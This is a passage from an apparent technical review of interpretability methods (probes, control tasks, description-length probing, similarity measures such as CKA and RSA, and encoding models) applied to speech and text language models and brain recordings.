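| RSA | Acoustic features, word meaning |
| Clustering after a fitted projection | Phones, syllable forms, syllable types, word forms, parts of speech |
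| ABX | Words with the same pronunciation but different spellings |
| Structural probe | Dependency structure |

Each choice is sensible, but comparing dependency structure with phones also means comparing the structural probe with a clustering score. To see how much that could matter, suppose again that two speakers' recordings of "cat" and "cut" differ only by voice and word, and that these two differences are at right angles. The voices stay 3 units apart during training, while the distance between the words doubles at every checkpoint.

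| Checkpoint | Distance between words | Linear probe | ABX, speakers uncontrolled | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | −0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | −0.07 |
| 3 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 0.64 |

A researcher would date the learning of the same distinction to checkpoint 1 with the probe, checkpoint 3 with ABX and checkpoint 4 with the silhouette score. A study that used the probe for phonemes and the silhouette score for words would therefore find that phonemes came first, even if both had developed identically. De Heer Kloots and colleagues used a single speaker, which removes variation between speakers but not the effects of neighbouring sounds.

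They dated learning by the update at which a score reached 95% of its highest value, which can also favour some methods. An ABX score that rises from 50% to 70% reaches that mark after about 83% of its rise, whereas a score that starts at zero must complete 95% of its rise. This could contribute to their finding that models sometimes distinguished words with the same pronunciation before they had finished learning word forms. Many of those pairs were present and past forms of the same verb, so the test may reflect grammatical context more than meaning.

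This objection is weaker against the finding that syntax is learned late. Attachment scores start well above zero, because even a chain linking each word to the next gets many links right, so the 95% rule should have made syntax look early. The structural probe was also the only measure that improved consistently across models when training continued to 200,000 updates. Parts of speech came later than phones, syllables and word forms, although the same clustering method measured all four. That comparison is also imperfect, because the fitted projections had 3 directions for the 4 parts of speech and 249 for the 250 word forms, and only parts of speech and syllable types required the projection to work on forms that weren't used to fit it.

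Orhan and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison by using the structural probe for phonemes, nouns and syntax. A version of the probe that learns which items are neighbours, instead of exact distances, showed similar learning over time. But they measured distance between phonemes as the number of articulatory features two vowels don't share, between nouns as steps in WordNet, and in syntax as links in a tree. These scales differ in difficulty, and the nouns were isolated words while the other items came from sentences. The order of learning therefore can't be due to using different probes, but it could still be due to the scales or the choice of items.

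A design that separated the explanations would apply several methods to every property at the same checkpoints. Let $T_{pm}$ be the number of updates after which property $p$ completes, say, 90% of its rise according to method $m$. On a logarithmic scale,

$$\log T_{pm}=\mu+a_p+b_m+c_{pm}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_p$ is how late the property tends to appear, $b_m$ is how late the method tends to detect anything, and $c_{pm}$ is what remains for that combination. With only one method per property, nobody can estimate $a_p$ and $b_m$ separately. With a full grid and several copies of each model, researchers can.

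Linear probes, clustering, RSA and ABX all work for phonemes, words and parts of speech, so most of the grid is easy to fill. For syntax, a linear probe can predict the position of a word's head, as Dugonjić and colleagues did, and RSA can compare distances between activations with distances in the syntax tree. An ABX test can check whether a word's activations are closer to those of its head than to those of another word equally far away in the sentence. Every method should use the same recordings and the same pooling. Each property should have a similar number of categories, and the test words should be absent from the training data. Each score should be measured relative to that of a non-speech model, so that a high baseline isn't mistaken for early learning.

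If syntax came last with every method, that order would be a property of the models. Large values of $c_{pm}$ would show where the order differed between methods. A property that a probe detected early and RSA detected late would probably have begun as a small difference between activations that grew during training. De Heer Kloots and colleagues saved checkpoints of all six Dutch models, so the test would require new analyses but no new training.

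## Probes and similarity scores in text language models

Two probes can disagree about the same activations, just as a probe can disagree with a distance measure. Since 2019, researchers working on text models have argued about which kind of probe to trust. Much of the argument concerns ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of word vectors that don't depend on context.

### Control tasks and selectivity

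Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to memorise. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging of newspaper text, with 45 tags. The control task keeps the sentences but gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always be a preposition and "ran" always an adjective. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

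$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real tags}-\text{accuracy on random tags}$$

On ELMo's first recurrent layer, four probes gave these percentages:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

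All four probes recover parts of speech about equally well, but one with 1,000 hidden units can learn arbitrary tags almost as easily, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this problem, but dropout, the most popular way to limit what a probe can learn, didn't. On a harder task, finding each word's head in the syntax tree, the probe with 1,000 hidden units had a selectivity of −0.7, meaning it learned a random rule slightly better than English syntax.

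Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because probes can recognise individual words more easily there.

### The information-theoretic reply

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that knowing a language requires memorising a lot, so a good probe needn't be bad at memorising. They also argued that the control task is unlike language because it gives every word exactly one tag, while a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best possible probe for random tags is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words.

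They proposed that probing should estimate the mutual information between the activation $R$ and the tag $T$:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)\;\ge\;H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

Here $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the average loss of a probe $q$. A better probe has a lower loss, which brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large it is.

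Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument implies researchers using a perfect probe would learn about the language but nothing about BERT. Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so a perfect probe could work out the original sentence from BERT's activations. The activations for a whole sentence therefore contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the words do.

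Their experiments compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's gain is the drop in remaining uncertainty about the label when the probe uses BERT's activations instead of fastText vectors. For parts of speech, BERT had a gain in only five of 11 languages, of at most 8.8% of the total uncertainty. For dependency labels, such as subject or object, it had a gain in all 11. The largest was in English, where remaining uncertainty fell from 1.00 bit to 0.45, a drop of 12% of the total uncertainty.

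In Turkish, the gain for parts of speech was −4.2%. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activation determines the word and therefore its fastText vector, but even the best of 50 trained probes couldn't extract all the information in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information. Almudévar and Ortega's usable information, described earlier, is one such definition. It equals the right-hand side of the inequality above when $q$ is the best probe in a chosen family.

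### Do the two criteria coincide?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between what the activations contain and what the probe has learned. They split a probe's loss into three parts:

$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. A low loss can come from informative activations, which make $I(T;R)$ large, or from a probe that has learned the task well, which makes the last term small.

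Zhu and Rudzicz then compared selectivity, measured in loss instead of accuracy, with the gain over a control. Both estimate the information in the activations with almost the same error. The errors differ only by terms that depend on the controls and the label frequencies.

The proof assumes that the controls are pure noise, but neither original paper's controls were. Random tags still depend on the word, which is how a linear probe got 71.2% of them right. FastText vectors are even less like noise, since they reveal most words' parts of speech.

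The paper's conclusion that the criteria "highly agree" is also stronger than its experiments support. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings on English, French and Spanish, then ranked the settings by selectivity and by gain. The two rankings correlated at only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call these correlations high because switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gave similar values, from 0.06 to 0.18. Both criteria favoured small probes and a light penalty on large weights. But with correlations this low, the choice of a particular probe depends on which criterion is used and whether it is measured by accuracy or loss.

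### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible, and the cost must cover the probe as well as its errors. In one version, the online code, she sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far, and its predictions shorten the code for the next block:

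$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on those labels. Each label in the first block takes the full $\log_2K$ bits. If a property is easy to learn from a few examples, the later blocks take very few bits.

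The table gives results for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, on the same task and model that Hewitt and Liang used. Each cell gives the result for the real tags first, then the result for the random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online codelength (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

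For the word vectors, accuracy is higher on random tags than on real ones, so it makes no sense here as a measure of grammar. Codelength is shorter for the real tags, as it should be. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs, and accuracy was misleading for eight of them and codelength for none. Accuracy was also higher for the first recurrent layer than for the second with one random seed, and lower with another.

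A different code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results. This method removes unnecessary units from the probe during training. On the first recurrent layer, the probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers when trained on real tags, but 272 and 260 when trained on random ones.

For parts of speech, ELMo's first recurrent layer scores better than the second on codelength but worse on selectivity. The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts performance on a control task with random tags, not because it uses accuracy instead of bits. Subtracting the codelength for real tags from that for random tags in the table gives 419 kilobits for the first layer and 602 for the second, so the second layer also scores higher when the difference is measured in bits. Random tags are harder to learn from the second layer, probably because it makes individual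 words harder to recognise. This raises the layer's selectivity, even though a layer could clearly encode both parts of speech and word identity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem with a probe that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. The probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure, called selectivity, it was the least selective probe in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't help with random labels. If that were true, a probe should learn those labels equally well from any activations.

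### Choosing probes for newer models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy. Researchers now also adapt them to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would restore a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning restored it more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on AUROC, a score that is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation.

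Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that if two language models always give the same output scores, then under standard conditions their final-layer activations can differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A property that a probe can read from one model should therefore be readable from the other by a probe of the same type. Among probe families with a fixed, finite number of parameters that combine linearly, only polynomials up to a given degree meet this requirement, and linear probes are the degree-one case.

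A quadratic probe helps when a property depends on whether two things match. Let $s$ be the subject's number and $v$ the verb's, each −1 for singular and +1 for plural. They agree when $sv=1$, which no weighted sum of $s$ and $v$ can detect. On an agreement task with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, a simple quadratic probe beat a linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC. A linear probe can therefore score low even when the property is present in quadratic form.

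### What misleads syntactic probes

The structural probe, which fits distances between activations to distances in a syntax tree, is quadratic. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) applied it and an extension, the Polar Probe, to Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT. The Polar Probe also predicts the direction and type of each link in the tree. They trained both probes on English web text and tested them on more web text and 80,000 constructed sentences.

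Distance between linked words was the main problem for the probes. Separating a subject from its verb by just three words, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deeply embedded links were also difficult. Word predictability made little difference, which is some evidence that the probes don't simply follow the model's word predictions.

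Intervening nouns caused further errors. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe often linked "moves" to "cat", and wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones. It made more errors when the two nouns had the same grammatical number, and even more when the verb was ungrammatical. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite earlier work in which a second noun of the same number made language models more confident about the correct verb form, so the same noun can improve results measured from a model's output but worsen a probe's results.

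Diego-Simón and colleagues also compared the trained probes with raw distances between activations, which involve no training. The probes recovered syntactic links much more accurately overall, but the two methods did about equally well on the most deeply embedded links in web text and on the innermost clause of sentences such as "The cat that the fox chases moves". The researchers attribute the result for the innermost clause to "fox" and "chases" being next to each other. The two methods may therefore agree there only because both favour neighbouring words.

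It's unclear how much the models themselves contribute to the errors. They may represent some structures badly. The probe could also be biased because most links in the training text join neighbouring words, and a linear transformation may not suit the way the models encode syntax.

### Similarity to a tagger during training

De Heer Kloots and colleagues avoided ordinary probes in their Dutch study partly because of the results in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018). Saphra and Lopez trained a small recurrent text model on Wikipedia for 50 passes through the data and saved a copy after each pass. They also trained separate networks to predict parts of speech, semantic categories or the article's topic. If the language model encodes parts of speech, they reasoned, its activations should resemble those of a network trained to predict them.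 They measured the resemblance with SVCCA, the form of CCA that first discards weak components.

In Saphra and Lopez's study, probe accuracy changed little over training, although the model's predictions improved and SVCCA showed that its activations changed considerably. The two methods therefore gave conflicting results about learning, and Saphra and Lopez concluded that probes are ineffective for studying it. As measured by SVCCA, the model learned parts of speech early, while its similarity to the topic network stabilised last.

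Two language models that differed only in their random starting weights had an SVCCA similarity of just 0.64, so that is roughly the highest score to expect. A language model was also more similar to a network trained on shuffled topic labels than to one trained on the real topics, so a positive SVCCA score doesn't prove that a model encodes a property.

The probe curves may also be flat partly because the first copy of the model was saved only after it had processed over 227 million words, so a probe could have missed most of the early learning. That can't explain the whole conflict, since SVCCA detected changes among the same saved copies. More likely, the probe learned which tag usually goes with each word, which it could do at every stage of the language model's training.

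### Fine-tuning BERT

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) compares BERT before and after fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a specific task. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and syntactic parsing. They then used small neural-network probes to test for eight linguistic properties. The table shows the original model's F1 scores for four of these properties and how the scores changed after fine-tuning.

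| Property | Original BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Phrase type | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Dependency label | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −18.2 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −6.2 |

Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the pairwise similarities of 5,000 tokens in each layer of BERT before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on MNLI and SQuAD mainly altered the top layers, while fine-tuning on parsing altered the model from about layer 5 upwards. The structural probe also began to improve at about layer 5 after parsing, but got slightly worse after MNLI and SQuAD, particularly in the last layer. Most changes in probe performance were small compared with the loss from using random weights, so fine-tuning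 hadn't erased the grammatical information in BERT.

The methods therefore agreed on how the changes were distributed across layers but not on their size. The two findings are compatible because each probe tests one property, while this use of RSA compares the model with its earlier self and detects any kind of change. Together, the results suggest that fine-tuning on MNLI and SQuAD mostly changed something other than the properties the probes tested. A researcher using only RSA might have concluded that the top layers had lost their syntax, and one using only probes might have thought that hardly anything had changed.

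### Similarity across model families

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared versions of ELMo, BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, a Transformer that learns to predict words in varying orders. Models with different designs often had fairly similar activations under CKA. But they found pairs of individual units that responded alike mainly within a model and rarely across models.

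Wu and colleagues ran no probes in their similarity study, so its evidence on agreement is indirect. They found that XLNet's lower layers resembled BERT's higher layers. In parallel work, they trained classifiers on individual layers. Good performance required mostly the higher layers of BERT, but the lower and middle layers of XLNet were enough. The two methods therefore give compatible layer profiles. Wu and colleagues left it to future work to combine the methods and identify the linguistic properties that similar layers share.

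Their fine-tuning results are easier to compare with those of Merchant and colleagues. CKA showed that fine-tuning on MNLI and three other tasks changed the top layers of both BERT and XLNet most. Merchant and colleagues used RSA and also found that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI changed the top layers most.

Models from the same family also resembled each other more than they resembled models from other families even when their weights were random, so some of the similarity did not come from training. A high score between two versions of GPT-2 may therefore partly reflect their shared design.

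### Deleting what a probe needs

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) is the most direct test of whether similarity scores agree with probes. It argues that a good similarity measure should respond only to changes that affect what a probe can do. Different random seeds barely affect probe accuracy, so a measure should place the same layer of two BERT models close together if only their seeds differ. PWCCA, the weighted form of CCA, failed this test because it placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA distinguished a change of seed from a shift of three layers, while Procrustes distance did so only when the shift reached four or five layers.

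For the opposite test, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and retrained a linear probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detected when the distance between the altered and original layers exceeded the usual distance between models trained with different random seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
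|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe started at 80%, and chance is 50%, so CKA detected nothing until the probe had lost more than half its advantage over chance.

The order follows from how each measure weights components, as described earlier. Suppose a layer has 768 components whose variances $v_i$ fall off as $1/i$, and a researcher keeps only the largest 23, deleting 97%. The three scores then depend on different quantities:

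| Measure | Similarity to the original depends on | Distance, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | $\sqrt{\sum_{\text{kept}}v_i^2/\sum_{\text{all}}v_i^2}$ | 1% |
| Squared Procrustes | $\sqrt{\sum_{\text{kept}}v_i/\sum_{\text{all}}v_i}$ | 28% |
| Unweighted CCA | Share of components kept | 97% |

The equal weighting that makes unweighted CCA so sensitive to deletion also exposes it to noise that varies from seed to seed.

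Ding and colleagues turned both tests into a benchmark. For example, they took 120 sets of activations, one from each of the 12 layers of ten BERT models, and chose the set with the highest probe accuracy as a reference. They then checked whether the sets furthest from it in accuracy were also furthest from it in distance. This roughly tests whether the methods rank models and layers in the same order. CKA and CCA did poorly on at least some of these tests, and Procrustes distance did consistently well.

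Ding and colleagues note that perfect agreement was unlikely because each probe tests only one property. The probing tasks were detecting sentiment and deciding whether a sentence answers a question, so the ranking of measures might not hold for grammar. On one set of models, none of the measures predicted accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data better than chance.

### Fifty training runs

All four of these studies used models that are small and old by current standards. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence on stability from ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia. These models are still small, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, but each run has 154 checkpoints, the first saved before training began.

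Description-length probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, dependencies, coreference and topic, produced scores that followed similar paths in different training runs. The scores began to improve after about 1,000 updates, or 2 billion tokens, and most levelled off by about 10,000 updates. The paths were also similar across model sizes, with average correlations of 0.99 for F1 and 0.98 for a measure based on codelength. Probes can therefore track learning, contrary to what Saphra and Lopez concluded, at least when the checkpoints start early and the method penalises complicated probes.

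Van der Wal and colleagues also measured the angle between the directions used by probes at successive checkpoints. The angle grew until about 1,000 updates, stayed high until about 10,000, and then shrank to around 20 degrees. It roughly followed the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes, but didn't directly track F1 or codelength. So the directions that encode a property can keep shifting after the probe's score has settled. This resembles the conflict that Saphra and Lopez found between stable probes and changing activations. However, the angle compares only the directions that the probes use, so it isn't a full similarity analysis.

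Few studies apply both probes and similarity measures to current language models. Klabunde and colleagues credit Ding and colleagues with the idea of testing similarity measures against probes, but their own benchmark tests the measures against the models' accuracy and predictions. Diego-Simón and colleagues' comparison of structural probes with raw distances covers models with 7 billion parameters, but only for syntactic links. Lee and Kondor come closer to combining the approaches. They align the parts of Qwen-7B's and Mistral-7B's activations that a set of probes can detect, then use the alignment to transfer safety probes from one model to the other without labelled data from the second.

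Nobody seems to have repeated Ding and colleagues' deletion test or Merchant and colleagues' before-and-after comparison on a model as large as those now in general use. The deletion test would be particularly informative because, if a few dimensions dominate a large model's activations, CKA should be even less sensitive to the loss of small components than it was in BERT.

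## Predicting activations from linguistic features

The components that Ding and colleagues deleted from BERT's last layer helped a probe but made up little of the variance in the activations. An encoding model measures that share of variance directly, using a regression that predicts the activations from linguistic labels, the reverse of a probe.

### Perfectly decodable, 1% of the variance

A decoder tests whether the activations are enough to recover a label. An encoding model tests how much of the activations the label explains:

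$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert h_t-\hat h_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert h_t-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t$ is an activation, $\hat h_t$ is the regression's prediction of it from the label, and $\bar h$ is the average activation.

Linear probes and encoding models can give very different results on the same activations. The four stimuli used earlier have activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), where the second number is the label. A linear probe recovers the label every time. An encoding model given only the label predicts the average activation for each value, (0, 1) or (0, −1), so it gets the second number right but misses the first by 10 on every stimulus. Its squared errors add up to 400, out of a total sum of squares of 404, so the label explains about 1% of the variance.

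A layer of 100 uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance, one of which is the label, would also give 1%. Standardising the dimensions distinguishes the two cases, because the share rises to 50% for the four stimuli but stays at 1% for the 100-dimensional layer.

As with CKA, a high score for a single numerical label guarantees that a linear regression can decode it. If a label explains 60% of the variance in the activations, it can be decoded with an $R^2$ of at least 0.6 on the same stimuli, because it must explain at least 60% of the variance in some dimension, and all the dimensions together predict the label at least as well as that one does.

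### Separating correlated features

An encoding model can take several features at once, which helps when they overlap, as word identity and part of speech do. A researcher fits one regression with both features, then refits it without each one in turn to see how much worse the prediction gets. Chrupała and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for picture captions, using partial $R^2$.

Suppose these are the results (the numbers are invented):

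| Features in the regression | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Words and grammar | 30% |
| Words only | 28% |
| Grammar only | 20% |

Dropping grammar lowers the fit by 2 percentage points, and dropping words lowers it by 10. Either feature could account for the other 18 points, and no regression on these data can determine which one does. The small loss from dropping grammar therefore means that grammar adds little beyond words, but the layer may still contain a lot of grammar. Residualisation assigns the shared part to the subtracted label by assumption, because it removes everything that label can predict.

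### What each direction allows one to infer

Neuroscientists have argued about this for longer than language researchers. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions encoding and decoding models each support. In their terms, a measurement is relevant for encoding if it varies with the experimental condition, and relevant for decoding if removing it worsens the best possible prediction of the condition.

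A unit can have one of these two kinds of relevance without the other. Suppose one unit's activation is the vowel plus the loudness and a second unit's is only the loudness, with the vowel coded as ±1 and the loudness as ±3. No single threshold on the first unit separates the vowels, because loudness changes its value more than the vowel does. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives the vowel exactly, so a probe puts a large weight on the second unit even though it has no connection with vowels. An encoding model would correctly show that the second unit's average is the same for both vowels.

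For experiments in which the stimulus comes before the measured activity, Weichwald and colleagues derive these rules:

| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Conclusion about the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The stimulus affects it, directly or indirectly |
| Yes | No | The stimulus affects it only through other measurements |
| No | Yes | The stimulus doesn't affect it, but it helps to interpret measurements that the stimulus does affect |
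| No | No | Neither |

Decoding alone can't show whether a measurement responds to the stimulus. A measurement that helps decoding may not respond to it, as with the loudness unit, and one that doesn't help may respond but duplicate information available elsewhere. If the measured activity comes before a response, such as a movement, even an encoding model can't establish that the activity causes the response, because something unmeasured may drive both. It can still rule out, as causes, measurements that don't vary with the response at all.

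The rules require some care when applied to language models. They assume that the experimenter can assign stimuli at random, but nobody can randomly assign parts of speech to the words of an audiobook. A unit that varies with part of speech may therefore be responding to particular words. The rules also assume that statistical independence reflects causal structure, which fails when units are exact copies. If a layer has two identical units, each appears irrelevant for decoding when the other is included, although neither acts on the other.

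### Reconstructing speech and text activations

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, applied both directions to the same activations. They studied the base version of wav2vec 2.0, a copy with further training in speech recognition, another copy that they trained to identify speakers, and the base version of BERT. They then described each moment of speech with five sets of features:

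- Acoustics consists of 25 measurements of the sound, including pitch and loudness.
- Phonetics gives the probability of each phoneme at that moment, as estimated by a separate program.
- Speaker has one column per speaker.
- Syntax includes the word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to its head, its depth in the syntax tree and the depth of the whole tree. It also includes the word's position and the number of words in the utterance.
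- Lexicon is the word's fastText vector, which has 100 numbers.

The recordings were 100 hours of English audiobooks. Shen and colleagues sampled up to 15 frames from each utterance, about 230,000 in all, and up to 10 tokens per utterance for BERT. They did not pool frames or tokens. They used ridge regression, which they call an encoding probe, to predict each activation from the features. They reported the unexplained variance, $1-R^2$, on held-out data, and measured a feature set's contribution as the increase in unexplained variance when they left the set out.

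Leaving out features also makes the regression smaller, which could by itself raise the error. To control for this, Shen and colleagues kept those features' columns but shuffled their values across frames, and the results barely changed. Ten more random samples of frames also gave nearly the same differences.

### Speakers and phonemes

Ordinary probes on the base wav2vec 2.0 model gave these balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies for each category):

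| Layer | Speaker | Phoneme |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| 7 | 47.3% | 69.0% |
| 9 | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| 12 | 94.5% | 46.3% |

The best score for decoding the speaker was well above the best score for decoding the phoneme, though the two tasks have different numbers of categories. In the encoding probe, however, leaving out acoustic or phonetic features raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out speaker features did, in both the base model and the speech recogniser. This held even at layer 12 of the base model, where the speaker was far easier to decode than the phoneme.

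Further training changed the features' contributions as expected. In the speech recogniser, speaker identity contributed less than in the base model, and phonetics contributed more in the upper layers. In the model trained to identify speakers, the full set of features predicted layers 9 to 12 almost completely. Removing the speaker features left nearly all the variance in those layers unexplained, while removing phonetics or acoustics made hardly any difference. Yet an ordinary probe could still recover phonemes from the same layers well above the baseline.

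That last model is an extreme case because Shen and colleagues had trained it on the same audiobook collection they used for the analysis, so it had already learned to distinguish the speakers being analysed. A publicly available speaker-identification model, trained on a different collection, gave results much like the base model's.

The size of each feature set is a more general problem, because a set with more columns can usually explain more. When Shen and colleagues compressed the 100 lexicon columns to 25, the lexicon kept about 57% of its contribution, and at 10 columns it kept only 29%. They therefore trust comparisons of one feature set across models more than rankings of different sets within a model. This problem matters less for the speaker features, which contributed less than the acoustic features despite having ten times as many columns. There must be around 250 speaker columns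 or more, because always guessing the most common speaker is right about 0.4% of the time.

Pooling could reconcile this result with the idea that voices obscure phonemes and words in distance measures, because the speaker could explain little of the variance in single frames but more once frames are averaged over a word. Suppose the speaker accounts for 5% of the variance of single frames, and everything else varies independently from frame to frame. Averaging the ten frames of "cat" divides the other 95% by ten but leaves the speaker's 5% intact, which raises the speaker's share to 34%. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the rise would be smaller.

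### Words and grammar

In the second experiment, predictions for BERT, the base speech model and the speech recogniser worsened more when the regression left out the lexicon than when it left out syntax. Leaving out syntax still worsened predictions for all three, even with the lexicon included. Both contributions were larger in BERT than in the speech models, and training in speech recognition increased both. Words and grammar had also been easier to decode from BERT with ordinary probes. Results were broadly similar in an extended set of twelve models, including HuBERT, WavLM and newer relatives of BERT.

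Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntactic information beyond what words explain, which would answer the main worry in *Wave to Syntax*. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because their syntax features include the word's position and the length of the utterance. Neither is grammatical, and fastText vectors contain almost no information about either. BERT's input includes each token's position, so some of the contribution attributed to syntax probably comes from position.

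The control for words is also incomplete. A linear classifier recovered the part of speech from the fastText vectors only 63% of the time. Adding part-of-speech labels could therefore improve predictions of a layer that encoded the identity of every word but no grammar, because the labels would supply information about the word that the vectors lack. A stricter test would give each frequent word its own column and put position and length in a separate set.

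### Language models and brain recordings

To compare language models with the brain, researchers replace the linguistic features with a model's activations and use regression to predict brain recordings from people reading or listening. Many of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The other standard method is RSA. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) reports that regression usually gives higher scores than RSA, so only the rankings of models can be compared across the two methods.

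*Blackbox meets blackbox* (Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues, 2019) used RSA to compare several language models with fMRI scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Two recurrent models, ELMo and GoogleLM, were the most similar to the brain data, especially in their lower layers. Giving the upper layers of GoogleLM and BERT more of the preceding story lowered the similarity. Abnar and colleagues note an apparent conflict with a 2018 regression study by Jain and Huth, in which the upper layers of a recurrent model better predicted regions known for higher-level language processing. The difference in method may explain the conflict, since a regression can give little weight to whatever context adds to the activations and RSA can't. But the studies also used different recordings and brain regions.

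Holding the model fixed gives a cleaner comparison. Beinborn, Abnar and Choenni (2019), in *Robust Evaluation of Language–Brain Encoding Experiments*, tested ELMo on four fMRI datasets and repeated each analysis with a random vector for every word. These are the results for 60 single words:

| Measure | ELMo | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, matching two predictions to two scans (chance 0.50) | 0.67 | 0.54 |
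| Regression, average variance explained per voxel | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| RSA, Spearman correlation | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Only the matching test clearly favours ELMo. The negative values mean that the regression predicted individual voxels worse than a constant would. The RSA correlation of 0.41 is lower than the 0.44 that random vectors reach. The regression rows use 500 selected voxels and the RSA rows use the whole brain, so the choice of voxels may account for part of the difference.

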